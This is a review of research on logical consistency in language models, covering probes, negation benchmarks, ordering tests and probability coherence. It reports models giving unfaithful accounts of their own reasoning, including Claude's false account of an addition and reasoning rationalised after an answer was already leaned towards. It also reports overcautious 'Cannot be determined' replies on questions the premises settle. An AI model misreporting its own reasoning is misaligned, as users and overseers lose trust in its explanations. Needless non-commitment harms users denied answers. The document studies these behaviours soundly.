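Part of the 39-point gap between the models' own answers and the probes comes from how the models used the solved example they were given. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, regardless of the numbers' sizes, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the numbers in the example. Mistral and one of the DeepSeek models had a weaker tendency to do this. Llama 2's accuracy of about 50% therefore mostly reflects its copying of the answer's position. All the models did better with up to five examples, but the small ones were still close to chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%.

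The probe also had 8,000 examples to learn from, while the model had one. Fine-tuning gives the model the same 8,000, and this alone removed four fifths of the errors. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 did slightly better than the probe had on the model's original activations. So these models didn't need a new architecture or a new tokenizer to answer such questions. It's harder to tell whether fine-tuning taught them to output the result of a comparison they were already making or to make a better one, because it changes the weights used for both.

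Adding the probe loss removed 38% of the remaining errors on average. Nearly half of that gain came from the DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The slight fall for Llama 3.1 and the tiny gain for Llama 2 could be due to chance on a test of 1,600 questions.

According to a footnote, the models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared numbers in the *same* notation with 100% accuracy. If the researchers drew these pairs in the same way as the others, this result doesn't rule out the error with 9.11. That error depends on both numbers having the same whole part, which random pairs seldom do, so the test would hardly have covered it.

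### What a probe can show

The probes support the claim that the activations contain enough information to work out the answer. This claim is more limited than what the paper's title suggests, which is that the models know the answer and can't say it.

A probe may correctly identify the larger of two numbers even if the model never compares them, because the probe itself may make the comparison. For example, if one activation holds log a and another holds log b, a probe with weights 1 and −1 computes log a − log b, which is positive exactly when a is larger.

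This is plausible because Yuchi and colleagues found that models represent size in roughly this way. A separate probe could estimate the logarithm of a number well enough to recover the number with a typical error of 2.3%, or 19% for numbers in scientific papers. The lower figure depends on a very uniform set of prompts. The result also qualifies Levy and Geva's finding, since a model can hold the approximate size of a number as well as its digits.

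But subtracting these estimates was no better than guessing when the two numbers were within about 15% of each other. The probes trained directly on the comparison did better, and much better for four of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those four models make the comparison themselves. That is plausible, though a probe trained directly on the comparison might also work by combining more precise traces of the two sizes, such as individual digits.

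Even if a model compares the two numbers, its answer may not depend on the comparison. Llama 2 may be an example. When the prompt contained only the question, the probe identified the larger number from the model's activations with 98.4% accuracy. When a solved example came first, the model chose a number by its position rather than its size. It may still have made the comparison in earlier layers that later layers didn't use, but the researchers didn't run the probes on prompts with a solved example.

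Timing may also matter. The probes became accurate only after several layers, and Yuchi and colleagues speculate that the comparison often comes too late for the rest of the network to use it. Across the seven models, the accuracy of probes in the first three layers correlated with the accuracy of the models' own answers, though seven models is a small sample for such a correlation.

To test directly whether a model uses the information inside its network, researchers can change that information and check the output, as Dalton did with carries and Levy and Geva did with digits. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B complete sums such as "375+0=" and altered the activations for 375 to change the tens digit to 2. The model gave exactly the intended number for 10 to 15% of such changes, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would be correct about 0.1% of the time, so the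 model does use these representations of digits, but it evidently uses other information as well.

Yuchi and colleagues ran no test of this kind, and they list as a limitation that "probing reveals representation, not usage". Their fine-tuning experiment is indirect evidence of a link between a model's internal representation and its answers, because training that made the comparison clearer inside the network also improved most models' answers. They didn't try their probes on 9.11 and 9.9, so it is still unclear whether a model that answers that 9.11 is larger also represents the correct order internally.

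## Negation and the contrapositive

Simple rules of logic determine when two differently worded statements must be both true or both false, so researchers can use them to test whether a model's answers agree. Three of these rules involve negation.

The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A". If the ground is always wet when it rains, then dry ground means it isn't raining. The converse doesn't follow, because a garden hose may have wet the ground. A double negation cancels out, so "it is not true that the shop isn't open" means the shop is open. De Morgan's laws cover "not" combined with "and" or "or". A traveller who doesn't have both a ticket and a passport lacks at least one of them, and a traveller who has neither lacks both.

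### One question in five wordings

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, by Alexander Gu and Alan Chen, tests these rules with a benchmark called CRTBench, which has 350 base questions, each with four rewordings. One base question gives two premises, that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version changes the first premise to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The double negation version asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". The third rewording asks "Is the ground not wet?", which changes the right answer from yes to no, and the fourth only puts the question in the passive voice.

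The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a family counted as consistent only if all five answers were right. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Base questions | Whole families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
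| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

The last three columns probably show how often a model's answers to the base question and the rewording agreed. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the model got both right. That can't be correct, because GPT-5.4 at high effort scores 95.4% on double negation but got only 92.9% of its base questions right.

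GPT-5.4-mini's errors on whole families came mostly from two of the rewordings. Its answer to the contrapositive conflicted with its base answer in about 80 families, and its answer to the double negation did so in about 54. All the other rewordings together account for about 29 conflicts. Chance errors don't explain the model's low score on whole families. If it had made errors on every wording independently, at the same rate as on the base questions, it would have got 0.989⁵, or 94.6%, of the families right.

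GPT-5.4-mini got roughly 90% of the questions right across all five wordings. If its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), close to its actual score of 60.3%. So the gap between 98.9% and 60.3% comes mainly from lower accuracy on the harder wordings, though the resulting answers still contradict each other.

This pattern is less clear in the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about as much trouble with the passive versions as with the contrapositives. On De Morgan's laws, Claude Sonnet 4 got 96% and every other model got 100%, though only 50 families tested these laws.

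Writing a contrapositive also seems to be much harder for some models than for others. In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write the contrapositives of statements such as "All mammals are animals", which becomes "All non-animals are non-mammals". Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.3% right and OpenAI's o3 got 96.8%, but GPT-4.1 got only 71.0%, and four open models got between 3.5% and 30.3%.

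In all such tests, a rewording may accidentally change the meaning. Gu and Chen checked their questions by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed. *FormInv*, a study of reworded theorems, reports that some paraphrases were wrong. But even a rewording with the same meaning could change a model's answer. Among 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 41.9% after such a rewording and DeepSeek V3 on 4.7%.

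### What more reasoning changed

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from none to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's score on whole families by 25 points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, but only because large changes in different categories cancelled out:

| Category | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
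| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 |
| Inference in several steps | 100 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "none") | 92 | 20 |

Reasoning first helps with nested negation because a model can remove the negations one at a time. These questions put up to three negations in front of a plain fact, such as that cats are mammals, and the answer depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even. But merely prompting the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* found that this kind of prompt reduced contradictions in deduction but increased them in abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation.

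The drop in accuracy on quantifiers came entirely from one repeated reply. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, including 24 of the 50 base questions. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key, and the model got the other 131 right. Without reasoning, it had given this reply only five times.

Gu and Chen see this as excessive caution. Huang, Hou and colleagues similarly report in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* that models sometimes answer "Unknown" even when the premises settle the question. Such answers can raise a model's score on a test that measures only consistency. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model that never commits to a statement or its negation can't contradict itself about them, but its answers are useless. CRTBench avoids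 this problem by requiring correct answers, as long as its answer key is correct.

### Whether "all" implies "some"

CRTBench's answer key may be wrong. In the traditional logic that goes back to Aristotle, "all A are B" implies "some A are B". In modern logic, "all A are B" means only that anything that is an A is also a B, which is true even if there are no As. So "all unicorns have horns" can be true while "some unicorns have horns" is false. If a CRTBench question states only that all A are B and asks whether some A are B, the key might list "Yes" as correct, when the answer in modern logic is "Cannot be determined".

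The paper contains no example of a quantifier question, and Gu and Chen plan to release the questions only once the paper is accepted, so it is unclear whether they assume that every category has members. Other benchmarks do specify this. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) makes this assumption and notes that it affects some answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition that made the same assumption. The entry's theorem prover used modern logic, which allows empty categories, so the team had to add the missing "some" statements to the premises.

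Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning moves models towards modern logic. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,600 syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Traditional logic accepts all 24 forms used in the test, while modern logic accepts only 15. GPT-5 followed modern logic in every case and o3 in almost every case, whereas the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, mostly accepted all 24 forms. On English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic 69.6% of the time without reasoning and 97.7% with it. GPT-5.4 may have made the same shift at high effort.

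Only five of GPT-5.4's 119 "Cannot be determined" replies were to contrapositive versions, which also suggests that the model may be following modern logic. "All non-B are non-A" follows from "all A are B" in both traditional and modern logic, so a model that follows modern logic has no reason to answer "Cannot be determined".

The main evidence against this explanation is that o4-mini got all but about 11 of the 350 families right, so it must have agreed with the key on at least about 39 of the 50 quantifier families. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model of the same generation as o3, one would expect it to reject the step from "all" to "some" too. But Zang and colleagues didn't test o4-mini, and it may follow a different rule.

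A model can be consistent whether or not it takes "all S are P" to imply that there are some S, as long as it doesn't switch between the two rules. Traditional logic includes this implication and modern logic doesn't. Jiang and colleagues told models to use "classical categorical logic", meaning the traditional kind. Given that all S are P, o3 judged "some S are P" to be true only 38.0% of the time. It also did badly on three other judgements, all ones where the two logics differ, and scored at least 98.8% on the remaining eight. Jiang and colleagues take such results as a sign that models waver between logical structure and surface patterns, but a preference for modern logic explains o3's errors better. However, when asked to swap the terms of "all S are P", o3 correctly wrote "some P are S" 96.8% of the time, which also requires that there are some S. So o3 mostly used the traditional rule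 when transforming statements and the modern rule when judging them.

In English, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed modern logic in 99.0% of syllogisms about things that exist, but accepted nearly all the traditional forms when the subject did not exist. One would expect the reverse, because inferring "some" from "all" is safe only when the subject exists.

### Why another benchmark gives much lower scores

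*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 linked sets on formal and commonsense reasoning. One set might test whether a model accepts a conditional but denies its contrapositive, and another whether it accepts each step in a chain of reasoning but rejects the conclusion. GPT-4.1 did best of the eighteen models tested, which included the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only 46.7% of the sets.

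Much of the difference from CRTBench comes from accuracy on single questions. GPT-4.1 got about 83% of individual questions right in ConsistencyBench, where a set has 3.86 questions on average. If its errors were independent, it would get about 49% of sets entirely right (0.83³·⁸⁶), which is roughly its actual result. GPT-5.4-mini did better on whole families, even though each has five questions, because it got about 90% of the individual questions right. Neither result suggests that errors are spread unusually across the groups.

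It is less clear why models get more questions wrong on ConsistencyBench. Commonsense questions may leave more room for disagreement about the right answer, while CRTBench uses questions built from simple templates. Surprisingly, reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also did worse on ConsistencyBench than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, whereas a reasoning model did best on CRTBench. This difference could come from what the questions cover or, again, from which answers the key accepts. *LogiConBench* notes that leading models had already passed 95% accuracy on earlier benchmarks of logical consistency, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how consistent a model is in general.

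ConsistencyBench includes a repair method that needs no further training. While a model is answering, a separate check uses natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another) to find contradictory pairs of answers, which the method then revises. Across 17 models, this raised the share of fully correct sets by 6.6 points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy on single questions rose by 2.8 points. If errors were independent, an increase of that size at GPT-4.1's level of accuracy would by itself raise the share of fully correct sets by nearly 7 points. The repair therefore seems to improve the score on whole sets by replacing wrong answers with right ones.

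*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* describes a stricter repair. It collects all the claims in a model's answers about a case, uses a logic solver to check whether they can all be true together, and revises answers until they can. This raised consistency across sets of answers from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on single questions stayed about the same.

### Naming what is not the capital of Spain

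On CRTBench, GPT-5.4's answers to a yes-or-no question and its negated version were consistent 98.6% of the time. Models do far worse when they have to name something. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" both times contradicts itself, even though almost any other city would be a correct answer to the second question.

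The researchers counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. When "not" was added, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 28.9% of cases and Gemma 3 27B, the best of the eight models, in 62.6%. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed theirs in 48.0% and 60.3%. People seldom ask negated questions like these, so models have had little training on them, and a reader might take the "not" for a typo.

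The failures were more common when a model was more confident of its original answer, even though knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. The word "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer. Other heads still favour the right kind of answer, such as a city, and certain neurons promote a default answer of that kind, such as Paris. No step reliably checks this default against the excluded answer. If the model strongly favours Madrid to begin with, the weakening may not be enough to prevent that answer, and if the default is itself the original answer, the neurons promote the answer the model should avoid.

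In one attention head, attention to the words that identify the answer ("Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the effect of "not" on the selected neurons changed the model's answer in about 41% of the cases where it had failed.

The researchers then trained the model to react more strongly to "not". For each question, they computed target scores for the possible first tokens of the answer:

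target = s + β(s′ − s),

where s is the model's scores for the original question, s′ is its scores for the negated one, and β is at least 1. They increased β until another token beat the original one by a margin that was larger the more confident the model had been. This raised the rate of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on the kind of question used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on five other datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did about as well by this measure, but the model learned to give the same few replies. On the kind of question used in training, its commonest answer in each category made up about 92% of its replies.

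### When "not" invites agreement

Some apparent failures with negation come from the way people use it. "Is it not correct that the shop is open?" can be a request to agree that the shop *is* open, a meaning that "Is it incorrect that the shop is open?" can't easily have. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compared these forms in questions about words such as "probably" and "must", with reasoning turned off where possible. On average, 29 models got 52.3% right with "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

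A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is much worse than guessing. If the questions are read as requests for agreement, 82.5% of the same answers are right, so Claude was probably answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. The double-negation questions in CRTBench also ask whether something is "NOT the case", so the same reading may explain some of the errors there.

Hasan and colleagues found that some language models contradict themselves when a question is negated. On valid inferences, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 95.3% of the time when the question was positive and 8.7% when it was negated, so it usually said yes to both a conclusion and its denial. Several other small models also favored "Yes", and some favored "No". The answer key is doubtful for some negated questions. For example, it treats "Savir might be at the party" as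 showing that it is false that Savir will probably be there, although the premise leaves this open. But the preferences also appear in the positive questions alone. On those, only 10 of the 29 models did better than chance both when the answer was yes and when it was no.

Next-token training may be one source of these habits. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes-or-no questions by adding phrases that invite agreement or by replacing a word with its opposite, such as asking whether a shop is closed instead of open. Many models said yes more often when the wording invited agreement, and they were especially inconsistent when a word was replaced with its opposite. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining, and later training did not fully remove them. Pretraining could produce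 the tendency to agree if people in the training text usually say yes to questions worded this way.

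## Order, reversed comparisons and probabilities that must add up

The claims "A is left of B", "B is left of C" and "C is left of A" can't all be true, but any two of them can, so a test that compares answers two at a time would miss the contradiction.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 12 models from 2024 and 2025. They asked about every pair of objects in a set, in both orders, and told the models to reason step by step. Some sets can be arranged in a line, such as 20 artworks by release date or 20 people by date of birth. Others are places on a map, such as the US states. For these, the researchers split an answer like "northeast" into an east–west part and a north–south part. The last set is a family tree.

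To score a set of N objects, they sort the objects by how many answers put something else before them, and count the answers that contradict this order:

score = contradicting answers / [N(N − 1)/2]

The denominator is half the number of questions because, for any order, either that order or its reverse contradicts at most half of the answers. Perfectly consistent answers score 0%. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, since it would contradict itself about every pair. Answers chosen by coin toss would score roughly 82% with 20 objects and 89% with 51.

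For the family tree, the score is simply the share of wrong answers, so it measures accuracy. The results for eight of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Artworks | Older historical figures | Recent figures | States, east–west | States, north–south | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 |
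| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 24.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 20.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 8.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's 3.7% on artworks means that 7 of its 380 answers contradicted the order. Noise could explain these few slips, because the score uses only one answer to each question. Other failures look more systematic. Lin and colleagues found that models sometimes gave an event different dates in different answers, or favored the answer "before". Models also sometimes discussed the two objects in the opposite order from the question and failed to reverse the relation at the end.

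Llama 3 8B did about as well as random guessing on the east–west order of the states, but much better on north–south. The researchers attribute such gaps to difficulty with negative numbers, since longitudes in the US are negative. A model that misread every negative number in the same way would reverse the east–west order and score 0%, so Llama must have made this mistake in only some of its answers.

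One test used 20 invented places, so the models didn't need to recall any facts. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every place, GPT-4o's answers were perfectly consistent. When it gave only the distance and direction from each place to the next, GPT-4o's east–west inconsistency score rose to 72.7% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.7%, while o4-mini's stayed at 0%. So GPT-4o could follow the rules of order but couldn't reliably add up a long chain of steps.

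The family tree also involves chains. It has 11 people in four generations, and ten stated relations are enough to work out all the others. DeepSeek-R1 inferred that E was the great-grandfather of Z and also the grandmother of X. These answers can't both be true, and both are false, because E is the grandfather of Z and X.

### Repairing an inconsistent order

The paper describes two ways to make a set of answers consistent. Suppose a model answers six questions about three points, two for each pair, one in each order. Five answers fit the left-to-right order A, B, C, and the sixth puts C left of A. The score is 1/3.

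The graph-based repair draws an arrow for each answer, from the point on the left to the point on the right. One arrow leads to A, two lead to B and three lead to C, so the order from fewest arrows to most is A, B, C. The arrow from C to A goes against this order, so the repair reverses it.

The energy-based repair gives each point a position x on a line. Every answer that puts point i left of point j adds a penalty of

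max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is zero only if j is at least one unit to the right of i. The method then moves the points in small steps that reduce the total penalty. Suppose A starts at 0.2, B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, so that B and C are in the wrong order. The total is 5.6. Moving A to the left or C to the right lowers it, while the pushes on B cancel out. With a step size of 0.1, A moves 0.2 to the left and C moves 0.2 to the right at each of the first two steps. The points are then at −0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, in the order A, B, C, and the total is 4.0. Further steps bring it down to 3, where the points are one unit apart and only the odd answer still adds a penalty.

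Both repairs follow the majority of answers, so they can produce an order that is consistent but false. Suppose the model's answers, whichever way each question is asked, put A left of B, B left of C and C left of A. Each point then has two arrows leading to it, so the graph-based method could start with any of them. If it starts with A, it keeps the first two claims, reverses the third and produces the order A, B, C. But if the true order is B, C, A, only the first claim was false. The repair keeps it and reverses a true one, leaving two of the three claims false. The energy-based method does no better. If the points start less than one unit apart, the pushes on each of them cancel exactly, and the points stay in their starting order.

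The energy-based method works well when errors are few and scattered. When Lin and colleagues randomly reversed a small share of the relations in the true order of the states, the method recovered almost the whole order. The graph-based method turned GPT-4o's answers into a map that resembled the United States, but it turned Qwen2 7B's answers into a consistent map that was close to random. The researchers had to supply outside facts to reach the true map. For GPT-4o, the right answers for 14 of the 1,275 pairs of states were enough to correct the east–west order.

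### Answering no to both questions

Unless two places are at the same latitude, one is south of the other, so a model that says no to both "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" contradicts itself. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such contradictions in 4,834 pairs of questions about places, dates, lengths and areas. Both questions in a pair depend on the same two facts, such as two latitudes, so these failures aren't explained by the reversal curse, which is the difficulty of recalling facts in reverse.

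One pair concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 198 times out of 200, often on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. Many of these wrong answers gave the reason that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of the answers might find its argument persuasive.

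The researchers chose fairly obscure subjects and used another model to remove ambiguous questions. They then sampled ten answers to each question, with step-by-step reasoning, from 15 models and one pretrained model without further training. They counted a pair only if

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points,
- its answers to all questions of that type, such as which book is shorter, leaned at least five points towards yes or no, and
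- the lean favoured the wrong answer to the question it did worse on.

They then had a model classify what changed in the reasoning between the two questions. Either the facts changed, such as a film's release date, or the argument did, as with the salt flat, or sometimes both. The results for ten of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Pairs counted | Of these, facts changed | Of these, argument changed |
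|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 51.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | 76.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | 99.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25 | 73.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 35.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | 14.3 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | 68.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | 100 | 15.4 |

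The lowest rates were 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Claude's rate rose to 0.25% with a budget of 64,000 tokens, because it sometimes made up reasons for an answer where it had responded with the smaller budget that it lacked information.

With only ten answers per question, a model that guessed at random would show a 50-point gap on about 4% of pairs. So for the eight models with low rates, the researchers raised the number of answers to 100 on the pairs they had counted as contradictions. Guessing would almost never produce such a gap over 100 answers, but an average of 76% of these pairs still met the criteria, so most of the contradictions aren't due to chance.

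Ambiguity is a more serious problem for the lowest rates. A human check found that about 2% of the pairs in the final set were still ambiguous, more than the share on which the best models contradicted themselves. For example, sources disagree about whether the Venezuelan city of Mérida covers 27 or 59 square kilometres, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used different boundaries when the question was reversed.

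### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the model leans towards an answer before it starts to reason, and then writes reasoning that supports it. Unlike Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59, this reasoning comes before the answer, so it appears to determine the answer.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models prefer a particular answer word for each type of question. A single preference for "no" doesn't fit, because the same model leaned towards yes on some types and towards no on others. The match between errors and leans doesn't help decide whether the simpler explanation is right, because the researchers counted only pairs where the two matched.

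The changes in the reasoning are better evidence. If a preference affected only the final answer, a model would reason the same way about both questions and then give one wrong answer. This happened, and may account for many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cases, most of which involved no change of facts or argument. But in most other models, the facts or the argument usually changed too. When comparing the locations of two Californian ZIP codes, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes claimed that the codes increase from west to east and, when the question was reversed, that they increase from east to west.

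This still doesn't show that the answer came first. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to a wrong answer. That could explain the cases where only the facts changed, which made up about half of the total (a median of 52% across eight models). It can't explain the cases where the model used the same facts and changed only its argument (a median of 18%).

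The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason. The best probe explained 67% of the variation in how often the model said yes to different types of question, including types left out of the probe's training, so these activations already contain information about the lean. But the researchers picked this probe from many combinations of layer and position, so the figure is probably too high. The probe also predicts the average for a type of question, not the answer to a particular one. The researchers didn't test whether changing the activations would change the answers, and they acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

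Forcing the models to choose explains only some of the contradictions. When they could also answer "N/A", Claude 3.5 Haiku's contradiction rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 13.49% to 12.81%.

### Probabilities of the parts and the whole

Suppose half of a town's residents are under 40, and a model estimates that 80% of them own a bicycle, compared with 40% of the older residents. It must then estimate that 60% of all residents own one, because

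0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

This is the law of total probability. In general, if the cases z cover every possibility and don't overlap,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where P(X | z) is the probability of X in case z. A model that answers 70% for the whole town is inconsistent even if nobody knows the true figure.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, split a population in two, split each part again, and so on. They asked leading models for an estimate for each small group, combined these estimates in proportion to group size, and compared the result with the model's direct estimate for the whole population. The two often differed. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) applies the same test to census areas and the smaller areas within them, and also finds that the estimates don't add up.

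When Wolf and colleagues asked models to answer as members of particular groups, the combined estimates were often closer to real survey data than estimates from asking about everyone directly. They conclude that models contain information about small groups that isn't reliably reflected in answers about everyone. But averaging could explain part of the improvement. If a model's errors on eight equally sized groups are independent and equally large, the error of the average is typically about 35% (1/√8) as large as the error on one group.

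Estimating the parts doesn't always lead to a better total. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two systems that sort short texts into categories. On one set of customer requests, estimating a broad category first and then a specific one lowered one system's accuracy by 22.9 points and raised the other's by 21.3. When a model's estimates don't add up, the mismatch doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

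### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

Estimates can fail to add up in a single round of questions just because a model's answers vary. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) therefore requires only that two ways of reaching the same estimate agree on average.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how much of the disagreement remains after allowing for such variation. In one case, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked in separate conversations how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct probability of closure is the average of the last two probabilities, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful or careless: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374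 = 0.307.

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the total from its other answers in log-odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. For some cases, each question had three wordings. Noise is how much the gap varies between wordings. If r is a case's average gap over the three wordings, the lasting disagreement is estimated from

lasting² = average of r² − noise²/3,

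because noise contributes a third as much to the square of an average of three. The results were:

| Model | Average gap | Noise | Lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
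| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but Gemini's persisted across wordings, while noise could explain GLM's. The lasting disagreement was also clearly above zero for Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though Sol's was very small. These estimates come from only 83 comparisons, so Claude Opus 5.5's true value could be as high as 0.14, even though its estimate was zero.

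Most of the lasting disagreement varied from case to case rather than following a single bias, although Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its totals and Haiku's tended to be higher. The disagreement was small when a case was a plain calculation and largest when the model had to put numbers on words like "usually" and combine several linked claims. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

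### Logical rules applied to token probabilities

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues applied a set of tests called ProbCT to 12 pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. ProbCT uses a model's next-token probabilities directly, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results. It tests logical rules, for example that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, but it doesn't test the law of total probability.

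A token's probability depends on how many other words could follow. The researchers therefore raise the odds of each token by a factor that is larger when many continuations are plausible, and treat the result, q, as the probability that the token is acceptable. The model violates the rule if "dog" is acceptable after "A golden retriever is a" and "mammal" isn't, so the degree to which it satisfies the rule is

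1 − q(dog) × (1 − q(mammal)).

The model passes if this exceeds 0.75, its value when both q's are 0.5. Surprisingly, larger models passed less often. The pass rate fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45.2% for the largest, and the Llama and Qwen models showed the same trend. When the test also stated that every dog is a mammal, the rate fell from 81.0% for the smallest Gemma model to 40.4% for the largest.

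Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. These models gave more probability to the specific word and less to the general one, which is probably a better prediction of text, because people more often write that a golden retriever is a dog than that it is a mammal. A model with q(dog) = 0.9 and q(mammal) = 0.4 scores 0.46 and fails. A weaker model with q(dog) = 0.3 and the same q(mammal) scores 0.82 and passes, mainly because it gives a lower probability to a golden retriever being a dog.

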